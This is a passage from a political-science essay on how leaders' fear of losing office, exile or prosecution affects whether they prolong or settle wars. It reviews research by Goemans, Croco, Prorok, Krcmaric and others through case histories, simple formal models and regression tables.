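A simplified sketch shows why both matter. Put the outcome on a line from 0 (the rival gets everything) to 1. Let $b$ be how much a leader's chance of keeping office rises as the outcome moves from 0 to 1. Keeping office is worth 1 and losing it is worth $s$, so conceding an amount $x$ costs her $b(1-s)x$. If going to war would cost her $k$ personally, she prefers a concession to war as long as it is no larger than

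$$x = \frac{k}{b(1-s)}$$

measured from the result she expects from fighting. Take $k = 0.02$. A prime minister with $b = 0.4$ and a comfortable retirement ($s = 0.8$) will concede up to a quarter of what is in dispute. A military ruler with $b = 0.8$ and a dangerous one ($s = 0.2$) will concede about 3%.

The sketch treats $b$ as constant, which is a weakness when it is applied to mixed regimes. In Goemans's theory, the leader of a mixed regime has a great deal to gain by turning a moderate defeat into a victory and almost nothing to lose by letting it become a disaster. For her, $b$ is large between moderate defeat and victory and close to zero between moderate defeat and disaster. This difference makes her gamble, and an average value of $b$ would hide it.

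Debs and Goemans report that their theory predicts which types of non-democratic regime get involved in wars. They also use it to explain why democracies so seldom fight each other. They argue that democratic leaders' tenure depends relatively little on how a war turns out, and that these leaders fare relatively well afterwards. The explanation that goes with Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson's results is nearly the opposite, that democratic leaders are careful about war because they would lose their jobs if they lost one. Both views imply that democracies avoid reckless wars, but they differ on what happens once a democracy is losing. A leader who expects to be dismissed for defeat has a reason to keep fighting, while one whose career hardly depends on the outcome can agree to peace.

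Conceding this easily can harm the country. A leader with a very small $b$ would give away almost anything to avoid trouble, including things her citizens value far more than she does. Her readiness to concede looks like a virtue when the question is what prevents wars, as it is for Debs and Goemans, but it can lead her to concede more than the state's interest justifies, which is the opposite of the gambler's mistake.

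### What war can give a leader

Some leaders gain from international conflict. In Goemans's data, those who started one had a lower risk of both regular and irregular removal, and the effect was stronger for irregular removal. A mixed-regime leader who came to power irregularly had a 33% chance of irregular removal over five years at peace. If she started a crisis, the risk fell to about 19% with a win and about 21% with a draw, and rose only to about 37% with a loss. The gains from winning a full war were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

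One reason is that a war gives a ruler somewhere to send her rivals. Goemans's main example is Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. By 1978 Uganda's economy was collapsing and Amin was purging his inner circle. After his vice-president, General Mustafa Adrisi, was hurt in a suspicious car accident, regiments loyal to Adrisi revolted, and some of the survivors fled into Tanzania. Amin sent troops after them. When Tanzanian forces retook the border area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting. The Tanzanian commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left them to look like battle deaths. Tanzanian troops took the capital in 1979, and Amin went into exile.

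War can also add to a leader's powers. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) used data on all conflicts since 1948. They find that democratic institutions weaken as soon as a conflict begins, keep eroding for nearly a decade and don't recover. Governments censor the media, purge judges, restrict civil liberties and suspend constitutions. These steps don't make victory more likely, and institutional instability makes it less likely. They conclude that war lets executives do what would be hard in peacetime, though it doesn't require autocracy.

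A prize like that would make a losing leader hold out longer. If recovery brings new powers as well as continued office, and so is worth 1.5 instead of 1, a leader with an $s$ of 0.5 will fight on with a one-in-three chance of recovery, where she previously needed a better than even chance.

How far this applies to wars between states is doubtful, because the decline in democracy appears only in first-time conflicts, civil wars, highly divided societies and conflicts that the government wins. A losing leader gets the extra powers only if the gamble succeeds, and even then she may not get them in a war with another country. Benmelech and Monteiro also measure what happens to institutions, not what leaders wanted when they chose to fight. One channel they identify is irregular turnover of leaders, so the person who gains the new powers may not be the one who led the country into the war.

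## Responsibility for starting the war

An average over all leaders mixes those who took their country into a war with those who inherited one. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, separated them. She calls leaders *culpable* if they were in power when the war began, or if they came to power during it and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. The label doesn't imply legal guilt, and it applies even to leaders whose country was attacked without warning.

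Australia's part in the Vietnam War shows how the label "culpable" passes from one leader to the next. Robert Menzies sent combat troops in 1965. His treasurer, Harold Holt, succeeded him in January 1966 and trebled the force to 4,500. Holt disappeared in December 1967, and the three prime ministers who followed him came from the same governing coalition, so they all count as culpable. Gough Whitlam, who won office in December 1972, does not, because his Labor Party had opposed sending the troops. A culpable government had already withdrawn most of them by then, while the United States was also withdrawing, so culpability at most makes leaders more likely to keep fighting.

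In *Understanding Leader Behavior*, Croco describes the data behind the argument as covering 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. If each state had one leader when its war began, about 105 leaders took over later. The other three-quarters were in office at the start and so are culpable by definition, which means the evidence on inheriting a war comes from roughly a hundred people.

### Why inheriting a war matters

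In Downs and Rocke's model, the public sees only how a war turned out. It can judge its leader better if it also knows who started the war. A defeat is fairly good evidence against the leader who chose to fight. It doesn't show whether a successor from the opposition has good judgement, because the successor may have run the war badly but didn't choose it. Croco thinks people find it easier to assign blame than scholars usually assume, especially on matters of security.

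Croco argues that domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose a war but spare nonculpable ones. Leaders know this while they are still fighting, so culpable leaders have a strong reason to hold out for a better result. She finds that culpable leaders do reach more favourable outcomes, and that those who lose are punished in ways that nonculpable losers are not. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) accept that culpable leaders face this dilemma but doubt that they have to keep fighting to escape it.

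On the scale used earlier, settling a losing war is worth only $s$ to a culpable leader who would lose office for it, but close to 1 to a successor whom nobody blames. If the successor would also keep office after fighting on and losing, the war hardly affects her survival. She is then free to consider the country's interest, but not obliged to. A leader who will escape blame for a bad settlement has no personal reason to insist on a good one, and she may want to spend the war budget on other policies.

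### What happens month by month

Croco divided the wars into 4,856 monthly observations to test whether culpable leaders hold out. In each month, a leader could continue fighting, win, or settle for a loss or draw. Her model estimates how culpability changes the odds of one of these outcomes relative to another. The coefficients are changes in log odds, so a coefficient of 0.646 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.646}$, or about 1.9.

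| Leaders compared | Fighting on rather than settling: coefficient (standard error) | Odds multiplied by | Winning rather than settling: coefficient (standard error) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leaders, allowing only for the war's length | 0.708 (0.306) | 2.0 | 0.998 (0.462) | 2.7 |
| All leaders, with further controls | 0.646 (0.361) | 1.9 | 0.968 (0.474) | 2.6 |
| Leaders who took over during the war, allowing only for its length | 0.976 (0.464) | 2.7 | 1.033 (0.615) | 2.8 |
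| Leaders who took over during the war, with further controls | 1.889 (0.415) | 6.6 | 2.100 (0.704) | 8.2 |

The other controls are the state's military capabilities, the adversary's war aims, whether the state entered the war voluntarily, and whether it was a democracy.

If a nonculpable leader settles for a loss or draw in 4% of months, leaving victories aside, an odds ratio of 1.9 implies that a culpable leader does so in about 2.1%. Within a year, 39% of the nonculpable leaders would have settled, compared with 23% of the culpable ones. That is a large difference, but the standard error of 0.361 means that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.9, a range that includes 1, which would mean no effect.

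Comparing only leaders who took over during a war gives a cleaner test of responsibility. Everyone who was in office at the start is culpable, so the full sample can't separate responsibility from other things that set first leaders apart, such as having led the country before the war. Dropping them leaves 1,285 months under successors, who differ in whether they had ties to a culpable predecessor. With controls, the culpable successors had 6.6 times the odds of fighting on rather than settling, with a plausible range of about 3 to 15. But adding those controls almost doubled the coefficient, from 0.976 to 1.889. Because the estimate moved this much in a sample of about a hundred people, it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

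Culpability also seems to matter more here than democracy. In the full sample with controls, the coefficient for democracy is 0.386 with a standard error of 0.253, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. However, the model has no separate category for mixed regimes, so it doesn't test Goemans's theory.

Nonculpable successors might also settle because of how they came to power. Exhausted countries may turn to the opposition because they want to stop fighting, in which case exhaustion would explain both the new leader and the peace. Croco tested whether recent battlefield performance, or a predecessor's removal because of the war, predicted whether a new leader would be culpable. Neither was a statistically significant predictor among 96 new leaders. This is only weak evidence against the exhaustion explanation, because the estimate for a predecessor's removal is imprecise (−0.525, with a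 standard error of 0.601). It is compatible with no relationship, but also with a war-related removal cutting the odds of a culpable successor to about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

### Why culpable leaders win more often

Croco's result on winning complicates the claim that culpable leaders harm their countries by fighting on, because persistence that ends in victory may have been good policy.

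Leaders may start wars they expect to win, which could explain the success of those who chose their wars. It would not explain the gap among leaders who took over later, since none of them made the original decision. Culpable successors still had 8.2 times the odds of other successors of winning rather than settling for a loss or draw, though the size of this effect is very uncertain, with a range from about 2 to 33. A governing party may also find it easier to hand power to a colleague while a war is going well, so culpable successors may have inherited wars that were already going better.

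Alternatively, a leader who needs a victory may try harder to get one, sending more troops or accepting more casualties to raise the chance of success. The country then gets a better result but loses more lives and resources. Whether it gains overall depends on the size of those extra losses, which a record of wins, draws and defeats doesn't show.

Fighting on can produce more victories even when it is plainly bad for the country. In the earlier worked example, a state could settle for 40 or fight on for an expected 22, with a 20% chance of recovery. About 20 of 100 such states would recover if they fought on, and none would if they settled. The leaders who fought on would seem to have done better if we counted only victories, although their countries were on average 18 points worse off. The monthly model also puts losses and draws into one category, so it misses the harm done by gambling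 for resurrection, which is the difference between a modest loss accepted early and a crushing one suffered years later.

Croco's finding is therefore compatible with persistence that either helps or harms the state. To tell which, researchers would need to know what terms each leader rejected, what losses the extra fighting caused, and how likely success was when the leader chose to fight on. Governments often keep rejected terms secret, and the chance of success is always a matter of judgement.

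It is also unclear whether fear of punishment makes culpable leaders persist. Croco uses culpability to explain why some leaders defy public opinion, and says George W. Bush was not exceptional in this. In January 2007, two months after voters gave the opposition control of Congress, Bush announced that he would send more than 20,000 additional troops to Iraq. The constitution barred him from a third term, so he had no election left to lose, and a coup or a prison sentence was not a realistic danger. Concern for his party or his place in history might explain the decision, but so might a sincere belief that the war was worth winning.

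The same problem affects successors. A prime minister who takes over from a party colleague may fear blame for the war, or may agree with the decision to start it. Either motive would make her slower to settle than an opponent of the war would be, and Croco's coding puts both kinds of successor in the same category. The statistical association between culpability and persistence is reasonably well supported, but the evidence that leaders are putting their own survival ahead of the country is weaker.

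### Do democracies punish the leaders responsible?

Chiozza and Goemans found that winning or losing a war had no significant effect on how long democratic leaders stayed in office. Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, argue that existing research overlooks whether people see the leader as culpable for entering the war and whether the country's institutions make the leader vulnerable to removal. This vulnerability varies greatly among nondemocracies. Croco and Weeks find that war outcomes do affect how long leaders who are both culpable and vulnerable stay in office.

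Two dictators who started and lost wars show why vulnerability to removal matters. General Leopoldo Galtieri, president of Argentina's military junta, ordered the invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and his fellow officers forced him out within days of the surrender that June. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost it the following year, and stayed in power until 2003. Both were responsible for their wars, but Galtieri had colleagues with the power to remove him.

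Democracies are nearly always vulnerable in this sense, so for them the reply depends mostly on culpability. But averaging over all leaders may not hide much, because only 20 of the 142 losing leaders in Croco's 2011 data were nonculpable successors. Suppose defeat raised the risk of losing office from 20% to 40% for culpable leaders and left it at 20% for everyone else. With those proportions, the average risk would still rise to about 37%. Democracies probably have a larger share of nonculpable losers, since elections bring opponents to power, but it would have to be much larger to hide an effect of that size. The null result is at least as likely to be due to the small number of democratic defeats.

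Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, argues more generally that researchers should look at the attributes of individual leaders instead of grouping them by regime. Regime still matters, though, because it affects what happens to leaders after they lose power, while Croco and Weeks study only how long they stay in power. A prime minister who expects a quiet retirement has very different incentives from a ruler who expects prison, even if both are culpable.

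### Civil wars

Losing may be more dangerous for leaders in civil wars, and the danger more closely linked to responsibility for the war, because the losing leader usually has to live in the same country as the winners. *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok 2013) defines culpable leaders as those whom their own followers and their opponents hold responsible for the war. Prorok collected data on government and rebel leaders in a random sample of the world's civil wars between 1980 and 2010, and found that wars were less likely to end while culpable leaders were in power.

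*Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (Prorok, 2015) found that culpable leaders were 69% less likely than nonculpable ones to make concessions to end the war, and 315% more likely to experience an extreme outcome, meaning a major victory or a total defeat. They were also 65% to 96% more likely to be punished for performing poorly. These are relative changes, so if a nonculpable leader had a 10% chance of conceding, a culpable one would have about a 3% chance. Similarly, a 5% chance of an extreme outcome would rise to about 21%.

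Gambling for resurrection should produce more extreme outcomes in both directions, so this is closer to a direct test than Croco's finding about victories. It still doesn't show that the gambles were bad for the people who had to fight. Leaders of wars over independence or survival, for example, may have less room to compromise and may stay in charge longer, whatever they fear for themselves.

Prorok also examined Angola, where Jonas Savimbi led the rebel movement UNITA. He signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost the first round of a presidential election in 1992, rejected the result and went back to war. A 1994 agreement also collapsed. Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002, and UNITA's surviving commanders signed a settlement six weeks later. Prorok concludes that Savimbi's vulnerability to punishment played a critical part in undermining the earlier attempts at peace.

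The timing fits her argument, but by 2002 UNITA, which had partly funded its war with diamond sales, was also close to military defeat. After the 1992 vote, government forces and their supporters had killed many UNITA members in the capital, so Savimbi had good reason to think that laying down arms would endanger his followers as well as himself. Prorok considers economic motives, commitment problems and relative power as rival explanations. Savimbi's death and UNITA's defeat came almost together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed to ending the war.

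Savimbi's record also shows that culpability can create the kind of commitment problem Fearon described. A leader who expects punishment for an unfavourable peace has a reason to break it as soon as she sees a better chance, and the other side knows this. Croco suggests that some leaders are more prone to commitment and information problems than others. A government that refuses to sign with such a leader may be acting sensibly to protect its own country, even if both countries would gain from a deal that held.

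### Coups against leaders who negotiate

Prorok's research suggests that the best time to negotiate is when nonculpable leaders take over, since they risk less by compromising. Sudduth (2020), in *Who Punishes the Leader?*, agrees that these leaders have more reason to settle but disputes that they can do so safely. She studied coup attempts against 311 wartime leaders in 79 countries between 1989 and 2015. For each attempt, she recorded whether the plotters were inside the ruling coalition, such as ministers and junta members, or outside it, as junior officers usually are.

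When a war is going badly, insiders have a reason to leave a culpable leader in place. They were part of the government that entered the war, so any of them who took over would inherit the blame. Junior officers carry no such blame and are the ones dying at the front, so they are more likely to turn against the leader. A nonculpable leader faces danger from insiders instead. As losses grow, she becomes more willing to share power with the rebels, and her ministers and generals have the most power to lose.

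The Revolutionary United Front invaded Sierra Leone in March 1991, when Joseph Momoh was president. His soldiers lacked weapons, transport and proper pay, and in April 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers overthrew him. Strasser was not responsible for starting the war, and he began a peace process once it was clear that he couldn't easily defeat the rebels. In January 1996 his deputy, Brigadier Julius Maada Bio, removed him because they disagreed over how to handle that process, including whether elections or peace talks should come first. Bio then restarted the negotiations, so the coup was about who would control the settlement rather than whether to have one. In the Philippines, by contrast, the senior officers who tried to overthrow Corazon Aquino in December 1989 objected to her conciliatory approach to the insurgents, although formal talks had not begun.

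Sudduth measured how badly a war was going by the number of government soldiers killed, and compared months at the 25th percentile of losses with months at the 75th. For culpable leaders, the chance of a coup by outsiders rose from 0.06% to 0.09% a month. For nonculpable leaders during negotiations, the chance of a coup by insiders rose from 0.4% to 1.6% a month. If those conditions lasted a year, the chance of an insider coup over that year would rise from about 5% to 18%.

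The figure for outsiders, 0.09% a month, comes to about 1% a year even when losses are high, so few soldiers could count on a coup to end a war that their leader refuses to settle. This casts doubt on Sudduth's suggestion that a regime has a "self-sufficient mechanism" for removing culpable leaders who prolong wars.

The evidence is also thin. The data contain only 20 coup attempts by insiders and 20 by outsiders, and only some of the insider attempts took place during negotiations. Sudduth's argument requires the effect of military losses to depend on the leader's culpability, but the estimates don't clearly show that it does. For coups by outsiders, the coefficient on losses is 0.233 (standard error 0.089) for culpable leaders and 0.157 (0.111) for nonculpable ones. Only the first is statistically significant, but the gap between them is smaller than either standard error. For coups by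 insiders, the coefficients over all wartime months are 0.159 (0.178) for culpable leaders and 0.372 (0.171) for nonculpable ones. That gap is wider, but it could easily be due to chance.

Still, the Sierra Leonean and Philippine cases show that a leader who didn't start a war can face a coup over how she tries to end it. Generals who have to share their power with former rebels may not forgive her for a compromise, even if voters would.

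## New leaders, dismissed ministers and safe exits

Someone with less to lose may replace a leader who keeps fighting because she fears a poor peace. The leader may also find another person to take the blame, or a country where she can live safely after resigning. Each of these makes settling more attractive to whoever has to decide. It is hard to establish whether they shorten wars, because a war that is going badly also makes governments fall, ministers lose their jobs and rulers go into exile.

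### Do new leaders make peace?

In the bargaining account, a government lowers its demands as fighting reveals how weak it is. Stanley and Sawyer (2009), in *The Equifinality of War Termination*, argue that this adjustment can lag far behind events and often resumes only after the governing coalition changes. They blame the lag on obstacles of preference, information and entrapment. Roughly, the people in power may want something that only more fighting can bring, may have a distorted picture of the war, or may be too committed to back out. They found a very strong link between coalition shifts and the end of wars in data on wars from 1862 to 1990 and on countries that fought between 1945 and 2006.

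Only entrapment has much to do with leader survival. A new government that reads the casualty reports more honestly than the old one will also make peace sooner, so peace after a change of government doesn't show that the old leader was protecting herself.

*Ending the Korean War* (Stanley 2009) illustrates the argument with events in the United States, China and the Soviet Union. Armistice talks began in July 1951 and stalled over whether prisoners should be sent home against their will. Dwight Eisenhower became US president in January 1953, Joseph Stalin died in March, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. Eisenhower had not taken the country into the war, which fits Croco's argument about responsibility. But Stalin's successors were his closest colleagues, and they wanted the war to end too. Kim Il Sung, who had started it by invading the South, accepted the armistice and ruled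 North Korea for another 41 years.

Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, worked out when each country lost soldiers in all the interstate wars in the Correlates of War, a standard catalogue. Countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened, but a short burst of heavy fighting had no such effect. New leaders without political ties to the leader in power at the start of the war were more likely to take over when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it once in office. This was especially true in autocracies. Weisiger treats their arrival as one way a country learns it is losing. Croco found no clear sign that recent battlefield results predicted which kind of successor took over, but her estimate was too imprecise to rule out his finding.

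If outsiders take over mainly in losing wars, some of the peace that follows is due to defeat. In Germany in 1918, military defeat caused both the emperor's fall and the peace, although the order of events alone would suggest that his fall brought peace. On 29 September Ludendorff told the emperor that the army needed an armistice at once. A new government took office within days and asked for one, and the emperor abdicated two days before the fighting stopped.

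Quiroz Flores (2012), in *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change*, noted that earlier research had assumed that this problem did not exist. He estimated the timing of leader change and the timing of peace together, so that unmeasured influences could affect both. According to PoliSciData's summary of the article, *Leader Change Ends Wars More Often in Autocracies Than Democracies*, the effect of leader change on peace depends on how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A change of leader never made peace less likely where leaders need few supporters, as in most autocracies, and never made it more likely where they need many. Some of the effect therefore seems real, but mostly in autocracies, as Weisiger also found.

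Quiroz Flores also found that the effect of a new leader fades as the war goes on. This fits poorly with Stanley and Sawyer's argument that new coalitions matter because war policies become harder to change over time. Both can be right if late successors often come from the same coalition as the leaders they replace.

The strongest evidence that new leaders often fight on comes from Cochran's *Will Putin's War in Ukraine Continue Without Him?* (2022), a study of 85 leaders involved in long, costly military interventions abroad. Among them, 86% of those who started such a war and 66% of those who inherited one kept fighting until they left office or could plausibly claim a win. France changed government at least nine times during its war in Indochina before Pierre Mendès France accepted defeat in 1954, and Mikhail Gorbachev was the fourth Soviet leader to preside over the war in Afghanistan.

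Cochran thinks successors fight on because critics can blame a leader for more than starting a foolish war. They can also accuse her of running it badly, giving up when it was still winnable, or accepting shameful terms, and a successor can face any of these charges. Some new leaders escalated a war while admitting in private that more fighting was pointless.

His figures can also support Croco. Of the leaders who started a war, 14% stopped short of victory, compared with 34% of those who inherited one. Suppose a successor sees an even chance of losing office over a bad peace, and rates a safe retirement at 0.6 on a scale where keeping office is worth 1. Settling is then worth 0.8 to her, compared with close to 1 for a successor whom nobody blames and far less for a leader facing prison.

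A losing country usually doesn't need a new leader to end a war, either. Among the losing leaders in Croco's data, 107 were still in office when their war ended, and 82 of those had led the country since the war began. Many of these wars were probably too short for anyone to replace the leader, so the figures are weaker evidence about the long wars that Cochran studied. Still, leaders who take a country into a war often concede defeat themselves.

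### Blaming the foreign minister

One way for a leader to concede and stay in power is to blame someone else. Quiroz Flores and colleagues think the foreign minister is the obvious choice. As the country's top diplomat, she is responsible for negotiations even if she took no part in them, so the leader can blame her for failing to get a better deal and then sign a worse one.

They tested this with a database of 7,311 foreign ministers and with 84 interstate wars fought between 1849 and 2003. Counting each country's part in a war separately gives 271 cases, 89 of which ended in defeat. They know whether the foreign minister changed during the war in 201 cases, and there was a change in 88 of those.

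Military failure can lead to a minister's dismissal and also force a surrender, so counting the dismissals that came before defeats isn't enough to show the effect of a dismissal. The model has two equations, estimated together, one for whether the war ends in defeat at a given time and one for whether the minister leaves office. It also estimates the correlation between the unmeasured influences on the two events. The table gives the effect of a minister's departure, where a positive number means that the war is more likely to end.

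| Model | Effect of minister leaving (standard error) | Correlation of unmeasured influences |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat, ignoring the problem | −0.089 (0.21) | assumed to be 0 |
| Defeat, two equations together | 2.793 (0.31) | −0.985 |
| Same, letting the effect of war length vary with the political system | 1.645 (0.82) | −0.674 |
| Same as the second row, only while the leader who entered the war is in office | 2.504 (0.31) | −0.99 |
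| Any ending, two equations together | 2.120 (0.43) | −0.877 |

The result therefore depends entirely on the joint model. The simple model shows no connection between losing a minister and conceding defeat. The joint model gives a very large effect, but this fits the data only if almost everything else that makes a minister leave also makes defeat less likely. Military failure should make both more likely. A correlation this close to −1 is often a sign that a model cannot separate two effects well.

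Some cases would push the correlation below zero. In June 1918 Richard von Kühlmann, the German foreign secretary, told parliament that military means alone could not end the war. The high command forced him out two weeks later, and Germany fought on for another four months. He lost his job because hardliners opposed a settlement, so his departure was a sign of more fighting. But cases like his would have to be extremely common to produce a correlation of −0.985.

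The evidence is also thin. Only about 40 of the 2,992 observations behind these estimates involve a defeat. Separating the two events requires a variable that affects the minister's job but not the war. The model uses the natural death of a leader in office, but this happened eight times and had no clear effect on ministers, so the model relies mostly on the minister's length of service.

Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with blame. It also appears when the model covers wars that ended in any way, including victories, where nobody needs a scapegoat. A new minister may instead bring a new policy. Once the model accounted for ministers leaving, leaders who had entered the war were no slower to concede defeat than others. Quiroz Flores and colleagues expected this because they think dismissals remove the difference. But the estimate also covers leaders who kept their ministers,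 and by the same reasoning, those who had entered the war should still have been reluctant to concede. The study doesn't test whether leaders who dismissed a minister escaped punishment.

A leader could instead scapegoat generals, envoys or perhaps one day an AI system whose advice she followed. Blaming generals is risky, because she needs their support to withdraw. Cochran argues that military leaders won't back a withdrawal if they expect politicians to make them answer for the defeat. He quotes General Alexander Lebed, who said of Russia's first war in Chechnya that politicians had left soldiers "to take all the blame" and that the army would never allow it again.

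Scapegoating also weakens the punishment that Downs and Rocke thought kept leaders out of reckless wars. A leader who knows that a minister can take the blame for defeat has less to fear when deciding whether to fight. Scapegoating may therefore help a country end its current war sooner but also make it easier for the country to enter another.

### Exile after Pinochet

A leader who has nobody to blame may still settle if she can live safely afterwards. Her opponents may break a promise of safety once she gives up power, and exile avoids this commitment problem by putting her out of their reach. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls exile a "golden parachute" and notes that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera. Goemans counts exile among the punishments for losing office.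 Exile is usually worse than retiring at home and far better than prison, so both descriptions can be right.

In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former military ruler, in London on a Spanish warrant. Although he went home in 2000 after the British government judged him unfit to stand trial, Krcmaric (2014), in *The Price of Justice*, treats the arrest as a shock to what other leaders expected, because no foreign state had previously arrested a former leader for international crimes. If exile was no longer safe for leaders responsible for atrocities, they should have become less willing to leave and more willing to keep fighting.

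He uses "culpable" for leaders under whom state agents had deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group, not for leaders responsible for starting a war. His tests compare culpable leaders with all others, before and after the arrest.

| Effect of having presided over mass killing | 1960–1997: coefficient (standard error) | Multiplies the odds or rate by | 1998–2010: coefficient (standard error) | Multiplies the odds or rate by |
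|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going into exile in a given year | −0.074 (0.269) | 0.93 | −2.100 (0.851) | 0.12 |
| Civil war ending at a given time | −0.231 (0.173) | 0.79 | −0.654 (0.264) | 0.52 |

Before 1998, a record of mass killing made no measurable difference to a leader's odds of exile. Afterwards it cut them to about an eighth, though the plausible range runs from about a fiftieth to two-thirds. The published version, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), puts the gap at about six times. Leaders without such a record went into exile at nearly the same rate as before, so the change was not a general decline in exile. A test that looked for the break anywhere between 1960 and 2010 placed it at 1997. The end of the Cold War doesn't seem to explain the change, because a record of mass killing made no significant difference in 1989–1997 either.

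The result on war length is weaker. The coefficient is negative in both periods but significant only after 1998. The two coefficients differ by 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.32, so the difference could easily be chance. The later period also contains only 94 pairings of a government and a rebel group. The evidence that these leaders stopped fleeing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their wars grew longer as a result.

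Charles Taylor's case shows why a leader might not trust an offer of exile. Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 and moved to Nigeria, whose president said he would not hand Taylor to an international court. Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, then pressed Nigeria to give him up, and George W. Bush refused to meet Nigeria's president until it did. Nigeria gave way in 2006, and a UN-backed court later sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison. Muammar Gaddafi received several offers of sanctuary in 2011, when the International Criminal Court (ICC) had already issued a warrant for him, but he stayed in Libya and died there.

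Exile still works if the host can ignore that kind of pressure. Bashar al-Assad, whose forces had killed huge numbers of civilians, fled Syria for Russia in December 2024. So the trend after 1998 doesn't mean that every such leader has to fight to the end.

### Prosecution at home and abroad

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can prosecute individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Prorok's 2017 article, *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, examined civil conflicts between 2002 and 2013 and found that the court's active involvement made a conflict less likely to end when leaders faced little threat of punishment at home. This effect shrank as the domestic threat grew.

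The scale used earlier shows why. Take a leader who rates safe retirement at 0.6 and sees a 90% chance of getting it, which makes losing office worth 0.54 to her. If the court's involvement cuts that chance to 50%, the value falls to 0.30, and she will fight on at much worse odds. For a leader with only a 10% chance of safety, losing office is worth 0.06. Lowering that to zero would barely change her decision, because she already had little reason to stop fighting.

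Krcmaric's examples suggest the opposite. Exile was valuable to Idi Amin in 1979 because he could expect death or prison at home. A court that closes off exile should do the most harm to peace in such a case, where Prorok expects it to matter least. Which of them is right depends on whether leaders in danger at home usually have a foreign refuge to lose, since an indictment changes little for those who have none. Rebel leaders may need a separate answer. Kim (2024) notes that researchers have paid little attention to their exile, although the expansion of international prosecution has also made it harder to offer them amnesty.

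An amnesty, a legal promise not to prosecute, doesn't guarantee peace either. In the 1999 Lomé agreement, Sierra Leone's government pardoned its enemy Foday Sankoh, leader of the Revolutionary United Front, and gave him a government post. The UN's envoy signed with the reservation that the amnesty didn't cover international crimes, which may have given Sankoh reason to doubt how long his protection would last. The war resumed anyway. Within a year Sankoh's fighters had taken hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage, and a special court later indicted him.

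### What prosecution might prevent

One can support prosecution while accepting that it can prolong a war. Krcmaric (2015), in *The Justice Dilemma*, found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. He argues that leaders who want to keep the option of exile have to avoid atrocities that would rule it out. If he is right, the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from killing civilians and leaves those who have already done so without a safe exit.

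Whether the threat does more good than harm depends on how many leaders it deters. Krcmaric's estimates imply that after 1998 the wars of leaders who ordered mass killings lasted roughly one and a half times as long as before, relative to other civil wars. Suppose ten leaders would all order mass killings if they had nothing to fear from foreign courts. If the threat deters eight of them, the other two wars last about 50% longer, adding about one war's worth of fighting while preventing eight massacres. If it deters only two, the other eight wars last longer, adding about four wars' worth of fighting while preventing two massacres.

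The fivefold fall would put the world near the first result, but it compares one period with another, so it also includes the effects of everything else that changed around the end of the century, such as how civil wars were fought. The exile result is less affected by this problem because it compares two groups of leaders in the same years. A reviewer in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) accepted that policymakers should expect longer but possibly less violent civil wars, but still thought they should not have to sacrifice accountability.

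Safe exits also have drawbacks beyond their effect on the length of the present war. They reward the people who did the most harm, and future rulers may learn from them that a war or a massacre need not end in prison. Sometimes they don't remove the danger. The powers that defeated Napoleon in 1814 gave him the island of Elba and promised him an income, and within a year he was back in France with an army. *I'll Be Back?*, a study of whether exiled leaders destabilise the countries they left, quotes the American congressman Stephen Solarz, a critic of Marcos's human rights record. Solarz thought that asylum for Marcos was "a price worth paying" to avoid massive bloodshed. That judgement is easier to accept after an exit has worked than to promise before the next one.

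### When the exit is too comfortable

An exit can also be so attractive that a leader settles too early. In the worked example, a comfortable retirement led one leader to accept 40 when her country could expect 52 from fighting on. An enemy could deliberately cause this by adding a villa, a pension and a guarantee of safety to a poor offer, gaining 12 points at little expense.

It therefore matters who offers the exit and when. An enemy has a strong incentive to offer a leader a generous exit tied to peace terms that are poor for her country. A neutral host or her own parliament has less reason to do so, particularly if she gets the same protection whichever settlement the country accepts. She would then have no personal reason to prefer the enemy's first offer to a better one later, but a generous enough exit could still make her settle too early.

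## Telling personal motive from national interest

A safe exit can persuade a leader to make peace only if she is holding out to protect herself. If she is holding out because she expects the enemy to break the agreement, she needs something else, such as foreign troops to police it. Anyone trying to end a war therefore has to work out which motive a leader has, though leaders with either motive may act and speak alike.

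In the earlier worked example, settling was worth 40 to the state, and fighting on was worth 22 when the chance of recovery was 0.2. That assumed the enemy would keep its word. Suppose instead that it might rearm and attack again, leaving the state with only 10. If the leader puts the chance of this at 70%, the settlement is worth

$$0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 10 = 19$$

so she fights on for her country's sake. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and from outside she looks just like a leader who expects prison. Both will say that the enemy can't be trusted. They differ only in what would change their minds. A guarantee that cut the chance of betrayal to 20% would raise the value of the settlement to 34 and persuade the loyal leader, while the other would look for a new objection.

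Every leader has some private stake in how a war ends, so finding one proves little about her motives. The test is whether she would have decided differently if her office, liberty and life had been safe whatever she chose. Nobody can observe that, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence.

### What could tell them apart

| Evidence | What would point to survival | How a sincere leader could produce it too |
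|---|---|---|
| Private records | The leader or her aides bring up an election or a trial while choosing a policy | Politicians discuss the politics of everything, and aides use whatever argument they think will work |
| Offers refused against professional advice | Generals and diplomats with the same intelligence thought the terms good enough | Advisers can be wrong, and a leader must weigh things outside their remit |
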